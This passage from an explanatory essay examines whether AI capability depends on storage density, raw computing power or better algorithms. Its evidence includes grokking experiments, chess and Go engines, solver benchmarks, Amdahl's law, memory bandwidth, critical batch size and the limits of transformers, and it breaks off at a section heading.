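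A model's capacity depends on what it has to store and how capacity is measured. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for a family of small models that learned random labels. But in all three sets of experiments, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

The number of physical bits behind each parameter matters much less. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision of each parameter from 16 bits to 32, capacity rose by only 9%. Allen-Zhu and Li went the other way and rounded the parameters of trained models. Rounding to 8 bits cost almost nothing, but rounding to 4 bits cut the stored knowledge to 0.7 bits per parameter. If these figures held for large models, a Rubin chip's 288 gigabytes could hold 576 billion bits of knowledge at 8 bits per parameter and about 400 billion at 4. Packing twice as many parameters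 into the same memory would then leave the model with *less* knowledge. (A model trained at 4 bits from the start might do better than one rounded afterwards.)

Models trained on the random sequences are also a counterexample to the sufficiency reading, and unlike Block's machine, they have been built. A model that has memorized as many of these sequences as it can contains about as much information as a model of its size can hold. It can reproduce what it has seen but is useless for everything else, because the next random sequence has nothing in common with the earlier ones.

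### From memorising to generalising

Ordinary text contains patterns, so Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with passages from the web. A model mostly memorised its training passages until they contained more information than it could hold, at which point its predictions of new text began to improve. With very small training sets, the model could reproduce the rest of a passage from its first 32 tokens. With large ones, it completed training passages about as often as passages it had never seen, so its successes came from general knowledge of the language rather than recall.

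Morris and colleagues tentatively explain this by suggesting that a model that has run out of room must share information between examples, and that this shared information is a pattern. Real language models are far past this point. The paper mentions one with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it has one bit of capacity for roughly every 500 tokens.

Less storage does not necessarily make a model more intelligent, because patterns take up room too. In the same experiments, the small models that had started to generalise still predicted text less well, on average, than a larger reference model. The amount of storage relative to the data seems to influence what a model learns, and a model with plenty of room and little data can memorise the data without finding a rule.

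Morris and colleagues call the switch "grokking", a term that comes from experiments on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. A clock with 97 hours has 9,409 possible sums. Experimenters train a small network on some of these and hold back the rest as a test. The network soon gets every training sum right and nearly all the others wrong, as a lookup table would. If training continues on the same sums, often for a very long time, the network gets the test sums right too. Researchers who examined the insides of such networks found that they had learned a real rule, which represents numbers as angles around a circle and combines the angles.

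With long additional training, the network's success on unfamiliar sums rises from almost nothing to nearly perfect, while its number of parameters, and so its storage, stays the same. This is evidence against the claim that intelligence can grow only if information density does. It isn't evidence against the same claim about computing power, because the additional training takes a great many operations.

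The clock experiments also complicate the explanation that a model generalises because it has run out of storage. The network evidently had enough storage to memorise every training sum, yet it still learned the rule. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* treats the outcome as a competition between how long the model takes to memorise and how long it takes to generalise. On that account, a shortage of storage is one factor that can favour the rule, but a network with storage to spare could still generalise early if the rule were quicker to learn.

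### Compression as a form of intelligence

Some researchers believe that compressing information and being intelligent are almost the same thing. Marcus Hutter, co-author of the universal intelligence measure, sponsors a prize for the smallest compressed copy of a gigabyte of text from Wikipedia. Prediction connects the two. A program that gives the next word a probability *p* can encode that word in about −log₂ *p* bits. A word with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. Better predictions therefore produce smaller files. Morris and colleagues note that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, observed in 1950 that more accurate models of English can compress text into fewer bits.

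To predict the end of a detective story or a proof, a program needs more than grammar, and a program that compressed every kind of text extremely well could probably do much of what we call thinking. Compression fits more knowledge into the same space, but it doesn't increase information density in the engineering sense, because a chip holds the same number of bits whether it is full of compressed text or copies of one page.

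According to the argument, a system shows intelligence by finding a short description of its data. A few lines of program can regenerate every entry in the 440-exabyte addition table, and whoever finds those lines has understood something about numbers. Hutter's prize counts the decompression program as part of the compressed file, so contestants gain nothing by hiding a copy of Wikipedia in the program. The models that Morris and colleagues filled with random sequences would do terribly by this standard. One of them used 6.86 million parameters of 16 bits each, or about 110 million bits, to memorise 25 million bits of data, so the "compressed" version was more than four times the size of the original.

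Some knowledge cannot be compressed into a rule, such as the year a particular university was founded. Someone who knows only that it was between 1500 and 2025 needs about nine more bits to identify the year. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) tested 93 language models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions about facts of this kind, from the well known to the very obscure. The share of correct answers rose with the logarithm of the parameter count, and newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. According to Li, however, better methods keep fitting more reasoning and instruction-following ability into fewer parameters.

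Li dropped questions that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right, which probably makes the relation with size look tidier than it is. This seems less likely to hide an improvement over time, so his main contrast may well hold. That contrast supports the modest reading of the claim for one part of intelligence, since a model with more storage can recall more facts, and good methods can't fully make up for too little storage.

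Even there, the returns diminish. Under a logarithmic relation, going from one billion parameters to ten billion adds about as many percentage points as going from a hundred billion to a trillion. Li attributes this to models learning common facts first and then increasingly rare ones.

### Rescher's conjecture

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a similar relation for science as a whole, in which important knowledge grows as the logarithm of the amount of raw information. Each doubling of the record would then add the same amount of important knowledge. The world's storage capacity grew 120-fold between 1986 and 2007. If its records grew by the same factor, the world would have gained only as much important knowledge as a library that grew from one book to 120.

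*Information theory and FOOM*, an online essay about how fast machine intelligence might take off, gives a simple argument for the conjecture that knowledge grows only as the logarithm of information. Suppose important knowledge consists of the distinctions we can draw between things. Twenty independent yes-or-no distinctions divide the world into about a million kinds, so it takes about a million examples to see one of each. Doubling the number of examples makes room for only one more distinction. The essay also gives a counterargument, that the logarithm may simply measure how repetitive the information is. In that case, knowledge could still grow in proportion to the information that isn't repeated.

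The essay's own growth figures don't quite fit a logarithm. In the essay, raw scientific output, such as papers and spending, doubles every 10 to 15 years, while important knowledge doubled perhaps every 50 to 100 years between 1600 and 1940. If both grew exponentially at those rates, doubling the raw output would raise important knowledge by between 7% and 23%. That is a small gain, but under a strict logarithm the percentage gain from each doubling would keep falling towards zero. The slower rate also depends partly on judgment. A commenter on the essay objected that people recognise a discovery as important only decades later, so recent work always seems to contain few important discoveries.

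The essay then argues that evolution shows the opposite pattern, with increasing returns to information. It claims that half the information in human DNA would build a bacterium at most, while 95 to 99% would build a chimpanzee, so the last few per cent must be worth a great deal. But the 95 to 99% figure measures how closely the two genomes match, not how much information each contains, and a chimpanzee's genome is about as long as a human's. Another commenter made the same point about software, noting that if you cut a useful program into pieces and rearrange them, you have just as many bits as before but probably nothing that runs.

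## How much do faster machines add, and how much do better programs?

In the early 1950s Alan Turing devised a procedure for playing chess, but no computer of the time could run it. He worked out each move by hand, which took 15 to 30 minutes even though the procedure looked only two moves ahead. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) cites an estimate that a 2017 computer would need less than five milliseconds per move. By that estimate, the computer would choose the same moves as Turing at least 180,000 times faster.

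A programmer could instead use the extra speed to look further ahead. At the start of a game each player has 20 possible moves, so there are 400 possible positions after one move by each side. If the number of choices stayed at 20, a program would have 160,000 lines of play to examine after two moves by each side. If every move multiplies the number of positions by *b*, a machine that can examine *N* positions in the time allowed sees log *N* / log *b* moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. A machine *k* times faster sees further by

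$$\frac{\log k}{\log b}$$

moves. With *b* at 20, doubling the speed adds less than a quarter of a move, and a tenfold increase adds about three quarters. If the modern computer spent Turing's full quarter of an hour on each move, it would see about four moves further than he did. (The middle of a game usually offers more than 20 choices, so the real gain would be smaller.) In Go, where the first player can choose any of 361 points, a tenfold increase adds only 0.4 of a move.

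A better program can reduce *b* itself. Once a chess program has found one reply that refutes a move, it can skip all the other replies to that move without changing its final choice. This is called alpha-beta pruning. If the program tries the best moves first, pruning cuts *b* to its square root and so doubles the depth of the search. Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes, enough to see about eight moves ahead without pruning and about sixteen with perfect pruning. To see sixteen moves ahead without pruning, IBM would have needed a machine 36 billion times faster.

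### What computing power bought in five fields

Thompson and colleagues collected records of performance and computing power in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. The chess record runs from a 1957 program that played like a novice to a 2019 tournament entrant. For each field, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation in performance that computing power accounts for | Data points |
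|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49% | 104 |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | error smaller by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 73–94% | 18–22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

The ratings are on the Elo scale, on which a player with a 242-point lead should score about 80% against the weaker player. The protein score measures how closely a predicted structure matches the one found by experiment.

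In all five fields, exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear gains. But computing power accounts for much of the improvement because it grew quickly, by 38% a year in chess, about 50% in weather forecasting and 95% in Go. In the United States, the average error of three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. Forecasters want to divide the atmosphere into cells one kilometre wide, with more layers and variables, which would take about 2,000 times as much computing power. If the fitted relationship between computing power and error held at that scale, the error would fall by another 1.1 degrees.

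Whether a "linear" gain is small depends partly on the unit. The Elo scale is logarithmic, since every 400 points of difference multiply the stronger player's odds by ten. A gain of 242 points therefore multiplies a program's odds against the same opponent by four, which is a decent gain from ten times the computing power. Forecast errors are measured in degrees, which are not logarithmic, so the weather record is better evidence of diminishing returns.

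The oil figure is hard to take literally. BP's computing power grew 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, and at 43 percentage points for each factor of ten, that would add 228 points to its success rate. Thompson and colleagues set this gain against a separate trend: with computing power held constant, the success rate falls 14 points a year as the easy sites run out. They also dropped three other oil companies because their data were too sparse or erratic. The record suggests that computing power helped BP find oil, but the size of the effect is doubtful.

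The percentages in the third column need even more caution. Methods improved over the same decades as machines, so a line fitted to computing power alone also captures some of the benefit of better methods. Weather forecasters also gained satellites and other instruments during this time. In protein folding, only five of about 200 papers allowed an estimate of the computing power used. Two of the five describe DeepMind's AlphaFold and its successor, which differ in method as well as computing power.

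Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim on experiments by people in these fields. For instance, weather agencies can test how much a machine twice as fast would help by letting a one-hour calculation run for two hours. Such tests are good evidence that extra computing power improves forecasts, but they don't show that it caused 94% of the improvement. The researchers partly concede this in their conclusion, where they credit computing power together with the changes in algorithms needed to use it.

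In chess they measured computing power in positions examined per second, so rewriting a program to examine twice as many on the same machine would count as growth in computing power. An estimate from the Deep Blue team provides a rough check on the 88% figure. Before its match with the world champion, Garry Kasparov, the team estimated that a machine ten times faster would gain 200 points. At that rate, growth in computing power would explain about 28 of the 37.6 points that chess programs gained each year, or about three quarters.

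### The same machine, 53,000 times faster

A cleaner way to measure how much better programs add is to keep the machine fixed. In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) did this with matrix multiplication, which combines two grids of numbers into a third. According to Mytton's *Paper notes*, they made the program 62,806 times faster by rewriting it. Leiserson's university lecture *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication* (2018) goes through an earlier version step by step. Each grid had 4,096 rows and columns, and multiplying them took about 137 billion additions and multiplications. The first program, written in Python, ran for almost six hours. The last one ran in 0.39 seconds, 53,292 times faster.

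| Change to the program | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Translating it from Python into C and letting the compiler optimise it | 59 |
| Fetching and reusing data in a better order | 15 |
| Using all 18 processor cores instead of one | 18 |
| Using the vector units, which apply one instruction to several numbers at once | 3.3 |

The last two changes together made the program about 59 times faster by using idle hardware: 17 unused cores and the vector units inside each core. The other two together made it about 900 times faster, mostly by removing wasted work. Python decodes a program's instructions repeatedly while the program runs, whereas a C compiler translates them into machine instructions beforehand.

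The order in which a program reads its data affects its speed because the processor fetches memory in blocks of eight numbers. A program that works along a row of the grid uses all eight, while one that works down a column uses only one before it has to fetch another block. When Leiserson changed only the order of the program's three nested loops, the running time fell from 1,156 seconds to 178. Another order took more than 3,000 seconds to do the same arithmetic.

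All of these programs carry out the same 137 billion operations and compute the same grid. The first used less than 0.001% of the machine's peak throughput and the last used 42%. The rewrites made fuller use of the machine without introducing a new mathematical method, and further rewriting of this kind could make the program at most 2.4 times faster.

Starting from Python also exaggerates the gain. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) warns that Python is completely unsuited to this problem. The speed-up is still nearly 3,000-fold when measured from the first C program instead. Leiserson tells students not to expect improvements of this size in general.

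But ordinary software wastes a lot of computing power. Three of the researchers behind the matrix example describe a common shortcut in IEEE Spectrum's *Software engineering can save us from the end of Moore’s law*. A programmer who needs to recognise only "yes" and "no" may adapt a program that recognises thousands of words. If each such shortcut is 80% as efficient as a custom solution, a program with twenty layers of them runs at about 1% of the possible speed. Programmers could work this way for decades because the next generation of chips made up for the lost speed. The researchers expect the gains from removing this waste to be large in some programs and small in others.

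### New solvers on old machines

A new method can reduce the number of operations that a problem needs, which none of the rewritten matrix programs did. One such problem is linear programming, which means finding the best combination of quantities within fixed limits, such as how much of each fuel to make at each refinery. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a comparison of successive commercial solvers on the same hardware, in which speed grew faster than Moore's law for 21 years. Doubling every two years would have made the solvers about 1,400 times faster over that period, so better programs alone produced a larger gain.

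The chief executive of Gurobi, which sells such solvers, designed the benchmark and had an incentive to show large gains. But the benchmark also stopped each solver after a maximum time. The old solvers probably reached that limit more often, which made them look faster than they were and the gains look smaller.

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compares old programs on a new computer with new programs on an old one. The programs look for a set of yes-or-no choices that satisfies a long list of conditions, a problem that arises in timetabling and in checking chip designs. A program that tried every combination would handle only ten more choices in the same time on a machine a thousand times faster. Practical solvers do much better by working out why an attempt failed and avoiding every later attempt that would fail for the same reason.

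One team ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 computer. The other ran three solvers from 2016 and 2019 on a 1999 computer with a Pentium III processor and 1.5 gigabytes of memory. Each solver had 900 seconds per problem. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports that the two teams solved a similar number of problems, so two decades of better programs helped about as much as two decades of better machines. Gwern, a writer who keeps a list of large software speed-ups, describes the result as a slight win for the new programs.

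The result depends on the choice of problems. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider needed problems that were hard enough to be interesting but not hopeless for an old solver or an old machine, and they caution that no such comparison can be complete. The result also depends on what "better machines" means. Moore's law predicts about a thousand times as many transistors after twenty years, but the newer processor's clock ran only 5.6 times faster (2.6 gigahertz against 467 megahertz). Newer processors also do more per clock cycle and have more cores, but a program benefits from the extra cores only if it can divide its work among them.

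### Why some problems gained and others did not

Solvers are a favourable case, because companies pay for faster ones. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) reviews the history of 113 "algorithm families", each containing the methods for one problem. (The figure of 113 comes from VentureBeat's *Improved algorithms may be more important for AI performance than faster hardware*.) About half the families had improved little or not at all, and 14% had improved so much that people could use them in entirely new ways. On problems of moderate size, 30% to 43% of the families had gained at least as much from better algorithms as from better hardware.

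A better algorithm often saves a larger share of the work as the problem grows. Suppose a shop owner has a list of profits and losses for *n* days and wants to find the run of consecutive days with the highest total. The obvious method is to add up every possible run, which takes on the order of *n*³ steps. A better method reads the list once, keeps a running total, resets it to zero whenever it becomes negative, and records the highest total so far. This takes on the order of *n* steps.

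The better method is thus about *n*² times faster. For a list of a million items, that is a trillion-fold gain. Hardware improved about 30,000-fold over thirty years, according to Computing Community Consortium (2024). For a list of a hundred items, the better method gains only 10,000-fold, which is less than the gain from hardware. The two gains are equal at about 173 items. In MIT's *How quickly do algorithms improve?*, Thompson likewise says of problems in general that algorithms become substantially more important than hardware as the data grow to billions or trillions of points.

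This kind of progress can also stop completely. Any method for the shopkeeper's problem has to read every number at least once, so nobody can improve much on a method that does only that. Some of the families that didn't improve may already have been close to such a limit. Faster hardware still helps with those problems, because it can process a longer list in the same time.

### From Deep Blue to AlphaZero

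Computer chess shows how quickly a better program can make up for a weaker machine. Thompson and colleagues cite Hippke's estimate that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a 486, a desktop processor from 1994. The chip ran at 100 megahertz, and a program needs many clock cycles to examine one position, so a million positions a second is a generous assumption. Even at that speed, the program would have been 200 times slower than Deep Blue, a handicap of more than 550 rating points on the line that Thompson and colleagues fitted.

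If the estimate is right, the strict necessity reading fails for chess, because a desktop computer could have reached Deep Blue's level of play with a better program. Thompson and colleagues also note that the cost of the hardware behind the leading chess programs peaked during the Deep Blue matches of 1996 and 1997 and then fell. The programs still went on to pass the best humans. In 2021 Stockfish 13 was rated 3,547, which is 665 points above the human record of 2,882. Taken at face value, that gap means the record holder would score about 2% against Stockfish, although engines and humans earn their ratings against different opponents.

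Deep Blue's approach was not enough for Go. Thompson and colleagues roughly estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing power to beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 as Deep Blue had used against Kasparov. With 361 choices per move, a blind search on a machine 7,500 times faster would reach only one and a half moves further ahead, so AlphaGo needed better methods to make good use of the hardware. One of them, Monte Carlo tree search, had greatly improved Go programs in 2006. It estimates the value of a move by playing out many possible continuations, spending more time on the more promising moves. Two years later, the developers of the Go program MoGo combined it with supercomputers, because the new method had made that much hardware worth using.

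There is another reason to distrust any estimate that divides progress into a percentage from machines and a percentage from methods. If a method makes each additional processor more useful, part of the gain results from both together, just as the area of a field depends on both its length and its width.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program of 2017, beat Stockfish at chess while examining far fewer positions. Thompson and colleagues say it puts more effort into evaluating positions than into searching deeply. It used a neural network to judge which moves were worth considering and who was likely to win. Stockfish at that time relied on fast search and on rules that its programmers had written and tuned. Measured in positions per second, AlphaZero seems to have won through a better method rather than more computing power.

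But each of those positions took much more computation, because a neural network performs many operations for every judgment. AlphaZero also needed a great deal of computing power before the match. It started with only the rules and played millions of games against itself, adjusting the network as it learned which positions led to wins. After training, it could recognise a bad position without searching for the refutation, as another program might have to. In effect, DeepMind had moved much of the computing from play to training. A fair comparison with Stockfish would have to include that training, as well as the programmers' work and the testing behind Stockfish's rules.

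Engines have since combined the two approaches. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small, pretrained neural network that evaluates positions quickly enough for the engine to keep searching a very large number of them on an ordinary processor. Engines can also look up the answer in tablebases when few pieces remain.

AlphaZero also widened the range of tasks that one method could learn, which none of the faster solvers or matrix programs did. The same learning procedure mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, with a separately trained network for each, whereas Deep Blue could play only chess. The wider range counts towards intelligence on Legg and Hutter's measure, though it covers only board games with fixed rules. It is less impressive on Chollet's measure, because AlphaZero needed far more games to learn chess than any human could play in a lifetime.

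A good algorithm may run on modest hardware even if discovering it required much more powerful machines. It is doubtful whether anyone could have developed AlphaZero's method on the hardware of 1997. It is also doubtful whether anyone in 1994 could have developed the chess program that would have played so well on a desktop of that year. Engine developers test small changes by having two versions play thousands of games against each other, which was much slower on the old machines.

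Overcoming Bias' *Why does hardware grow like algorithms* suggests that the two have improved at similar rates because there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, most of them hard to explore until hardware improves. If so, a comparison on fixed hardware understates how much faster machines contribute, because it leaves out the computing power used to find the better program. The post therefore predicted that parallel algorithms would continue to improve as fast as before, since chips had stopped getting much faster at doing one step after another but were still gaining parallel capacity. Neural networks, whose arithmetic divides easily among many processors, fit that prediction well.

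## Can more parallel operations replace steps taken in sequence?

Throughput alone doesn't determine how long a calculation takes. A machine with one processor that performs a trillion operations a second has the same throughput as a machine with a million processors that each perform a million operations a second. The second machine is a little like a brain, with its many slow neurons. Either machine can add a trillion separate pairs of numbers in one second. But if a calculation consists of a trillion steps, and every step needs the result of the one before, the second machine can use only one processor at a time. It takes eleven and a half days, while the first machine still takes one second.

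Most tasks mix both kinds of work. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out how much extra processors can help with such a task. Suppose it takes 100 minutes on one processor, and any number of processors can share 95 of those minutes. With 1,000 processors the shared part takes 5.7 seconds, but the other five minutes remain, so the whole task is only 19.6 times faster. In general, if *n* processors share a fraction *p* of the work, the time falls from 1 to (1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*, and the speed-up is

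$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/n}$$

With *p* at 95%, no number of processors makes the task more than 20 times faster. Going from 1,000 processors to 2,000 raises the speed-up from 19.6 to 19.8, while keeping 1,000 and running the sequential five minutes twice as fast raises it to 38.5.

Amdahl's law applies to a task of fixed size. John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with bigger machines usually take on bigger tasks. If the sequential part still takes five minutes and the 1,000 processors spend another 95 minutes on shared work, they do as much in 100 minutes as one processor would do in 95,005 minutes, a gain of 950 times. Weather agencies benefit this way when they divide the atmosphere into more cells. But they still have to calculate the weather at noon before the weather at one o'clock, and a longer forecast requires more steps in sequence.

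### Why chips became parallel

Until the early 2000s, even purely sequential programs ran faster on each new generation of chips, because smaller transistors allowed higher clock speeds. Smaller transistors also worked at lower voltages, which limited the heat. Then engineers could no longer lower the voltage much without transistors leaking current while switched off, so raising the clock speed as before would have overheated the chips.

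The power a chip uses for switching grows with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage. Since a faster clock also needs a higher voltage, power grows roughly with the cube of the clock speed. Two processors at 80% of full speed therefore use about as much power as one at full speed (2 × 0.8³ is 1.02), and together they do up to 1.6 times as much work. Chip makers therefore used their growing supply of transistors to put several processor cores on one chip, and later to build GPUs with thousands of simple arithmetic units. Since then, higher density has mostly increased how many operations a chip can do at once, and has done much less to shorten the time each one takes.

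### The memory bottleneck

Work that divides perfectly can still leave a chip idle if the data arrive too slowly. Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) estimate in *AI and Memory Wall* that the peak arithmetic throughput of server hardware tripled every two years over two decades. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data move between memory and processor, grew only 1.6-fold every two years, and the bandwidth of connections between chips grew 1.4-fold. Over the whole period, throughput grew 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 100-fold and connection bandwidth 30-fold.

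How much this matters depends on how many operations a program performs for each byte it fetches. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate that an H100 can perform about 299 multiply-and-add operations in the time it takes to move one byte. To multiply two square grids with *d* rows, a chip performs *d*³ of these operations and moves at least 3*d*² numbers. At one byte per number, that is *d*/3 operations per byte, so grids with fewer than about 900 rows leave arithmetic units idle. A language model writing for a single user uses each parameter once per read, as in the Rubin example, so an H100 would reach about a third of 1% of its peak throughput.

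Gholami and colleagues measured this effect on an Intel processor with two older models of nearly the same size. BERT reads a whole text at once, while GPT-2 writes one token at a time. GPT-2 took much longer, although the two needed about the same number of operations. The researchers add that the problem may not arise when a model reads a long document.

On more recent chips, memory bandwidth has lagged less behind arithmetic. From NVIDIA's A100 to its B200, 16-bit arithmetic throughput grew about sevenfold and memory bandwidth about fourfold, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). At the older rates, a sevenfold gain in arithmetic would have come with only a 2.3-fold gain in bandwidth. Buyers pay for this improvement, and Epoch AI's Venkat Somala estimates that memory makes up 63% of the component costs of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024.

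The makers Groq and Cerebras instead place fast memory on the same chip as the arithmetic units. A Groq chip reads this memory at about 80 terabytes a second but has room for only hundreds of megabytes, so a large model needs many chips. (In Lloyd's black-hole computer, communication would not be a bottleneck.)

Memory bandwidth may be a better guide than computing capacity to how much work AI chips can do for users. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. It also finds that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 has been growing 4.1-fold a year, which is closer to the growth in agent capacity. However, the rates may cover different periods, and better software could also explain part of why agent capacity grew faster than computing capacity.

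### How much of the peak a training run achieves

Training uses the arithmetic units better because it processes many tokens with each read of the parameters. Each training token takes about six operations per parameter: two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. To calculate the share of the hardware's peak throughput that training uses, engineers multiply the total operations per token by the number of tokens processed per second, then divide by that peak. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming for more than 40% and looking for a fault if the figure is below 30%.

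*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes training Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a Swiss supercomputer. Each of 4,096 chips processed about 723 tokens a second, which took about 3 × 10^14 operations. The chips belong to the same generation as the H100, whose 16-bit peak is about 10^15 operations a second, so the run achieved roughly 30% of that peak. In tests with 32 to 4,096 chips, the largest group reached about 80% of the speed that perfect division of the work would have given. Communication was the main bottleneck. The chips exchanged many small messages, each with a fixed delay, and the engineers gained speed by combining them into fewer, larger ones.

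Other groups have had worse results. *When Scaling Fails* (2026) reports that training often speeds up well on a few machines but levels off as more are added, because all the chips have to wait for the slowest one or for a congested network. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) covers models that send each token to only a few of their many sub-networks. The engineers cut the main communication delay to under 10% of the training time, but the separate multiplications had become too small to keep the chips fully busy.

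### When larger batches stop saving time

Training a model takes a sequence of steps. Each step runs the model on a batch of examples, calculates which small change to its parameters would reduce its error on them, and makes that change. The next step starts from the new parameters, so it can't begin until the current one finishes. Processors can process the examples within a batch in parallel, so larger batches can use more processors.

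A larger batch also gives a more accurate estimate of the best change, just as a larger poll gives a more accurate estimate of public opinion. Once the estimate is accurate enough, additional examples barely alter it. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, describe the resulting trade-off with the relation

$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}} - 1\right)\left(\frac{E}{E_{\min}} - 1\right) = 1$$

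Here *S* is the number of steps training takes to reach a given level of performance, and *E* is the number of examples it processes in those steps. *S*min is the fewest possible steps, which training approaches only with very large batches, and *E*min is the fewest possible examples, which it approaches only with very small batches. The critical batch size is *E*min divided by *S*min.

| Batch size (critical size = 1) | Steps (minimum = 1) | Examples (minimum = 1) |
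|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 101 |

If each step takes the same time, increasing the batch from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size cuts training time by a factor of 5.5 and less than doubles the work. The next tenfold increase cuts the time by a factor of only 1.8 and takes 5.5 times the work. The one after that saves 8% of the time and takes nine times the work. Since *E* is the batch size *B* multiplied by *S*, the relation simplifies to *S* = *S*min + *E*min/*B*. This has the same form as Amdahl's law, because larger batches reduce only the second term.

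McCandlish and colleagues derive the relation from assumptions that they admit are unfounded, so its support comes from experiments. They tested it on tasks including image recognition, text, Atari games and the video game Dota 2. A statistic based on how much the model's update would vary from one example in a batch to another predicted the largest useful batch size to within about a factor of ten. That size ranged from tens of thousands of examples for one image dataset to millions for Dota 2.

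For language models, *Power Lines* (2025) reports an earlier estimate that the critical batch size is 22.91 × *D*^0.47 tokens, where *D* is the number of training tokens. By this formula, a model trained on ten times as much text can use batches about three times as large but still needs 3.4 times as many steps in sequence. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) likewise attributes most of the growth in critical batch size to the amount of training text.

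The formula comes from a model with only 302 million parameters, and the training method can probably shift it. For 10.4 billion tokens it gives a critical size of about 1.2 million tokens. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) trained on that much text with a different method and found almost no loss of quality at batches of up to 2 million. (It also defined the critical size differently, as the point where quality falls significantly for a fixed amount of text.)

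### The largest possible training run

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combine these limits to estimate how large a three-month training run could be. In each step, the data must pass through all the model's layers and back, which they simplify to four rounds of multiplication per layer. Each round takes at least about 9 microseconds, however many chips are used, because starting a calculation and exchanging the results both take time. A model with 100 layers therefore needs at least 3.6 milliseconds per step and can complete about 2.2 billion steps in three months. At 4 million tokens per step and the usual 20 training tokens per parameter, the largest possible run is about 2 × 10^31 operations.

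Efficiency starts to fall much earlier, at about 2 × 10^28 operations. To finish a larger run in the same three months, engineers must divide the work among more chips. Each chip then multiplies smaller grids and performs fewer operations for every byte it receives. Adding chips still shortens the training, although each chip contributes less, until the fixed delays dominate and more chips no longer help.

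The estimate of 2 × 10^28 depends heavily on how quickly the critical batch size grows. In their main scenario, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows with the sixth root of training compute. If it grew with the cube root, as the Chinese AI company DeepSeek has reported, the estimate would rise to 3 × 10^33. *Power Lines* gives a rate between the two, roughly the fourth root when training text grows in proportion to model size. The main scenario may therefore be too pessimistic, though going from a model with 302 million parameters to one with trillions is a large extrapolation.

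Better hardware could also allow efficient training to continue up to about 5 × 10^31 operations, if connections between all chips were as fast as those inside a single machine and delays were ten times shorter. Cost might limit training before then, because Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a run of 10^30 operations would cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

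These limits affect how long a model takes to train. Another limit applies when a trained model answers. Language models use a design called the transformer, which passes text through a fixed number of layers, often around a hundred in the largest models. Within a layer, the calculations for all parts of the text can run at the same time. Making a model wider adds operations to each layer but does not add layers, so the number of steps in sequence stays the same.

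Rule 110 is a simple system that generates a pattern row by row, starting from a row of black and white cells. A list of eight cases determines the colour of each cell in the next row from the colours of the cell above it and that cell's two neighbours. Many processors can colour a whole row at once, but the only known general method for finding the colour of a cell in the millionth row is to work through the rows in order. Complexity theorists have proved that a large shortcut for Rule 110 would give a similar shortcut for every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time. Most of them think it very unlikely that every such problem has one.

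*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reviews proofs about what transformers can compute when they answer immediately. Nearly all the results place these transformers in TC0, the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve with a number of components that grows moderately with the size of the input. If the common belief about shortcuts is right, predicting Rule 110 lies outside this class, and no such transformer can give the right answer for runs of every length.

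An extremely wide model could get around the limit by storing the answers, but a row of 300 cells has about 10^90 possible starting states, as many as the bits in Lloyd's estimate for the observable universe. If a transformer must answer immediately, any realistic increase in width gives it more operations per second but still leaves it unable to solve the general problem. This counts against the claim that more throughput is enough for more intelligence.

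The model can overcome this limit by writing down intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. It reads the tokens it has written before it produces the next one, so each token adds another pass through all the layers. For Rule 110, it could write out one row after another. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a proof by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that if the number of written steps may grow as some fixed power of the problem's length, such transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in a number of steps that also grows as some fixed power of the length. With no limit on the number of steps, they can imitate any computer program, because the written tokens can serve as memory.

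Writing out steps takes more operations in total but does not require a faster chip. A model can therefore solve more problems on the same hardware if its users wait longer, which is evidence against the claim that capability can grow only if throughput does. But the proofs show only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them, and a model can write a long chain of thought and still get the rows wrong.

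### The serial scaling hypothesis

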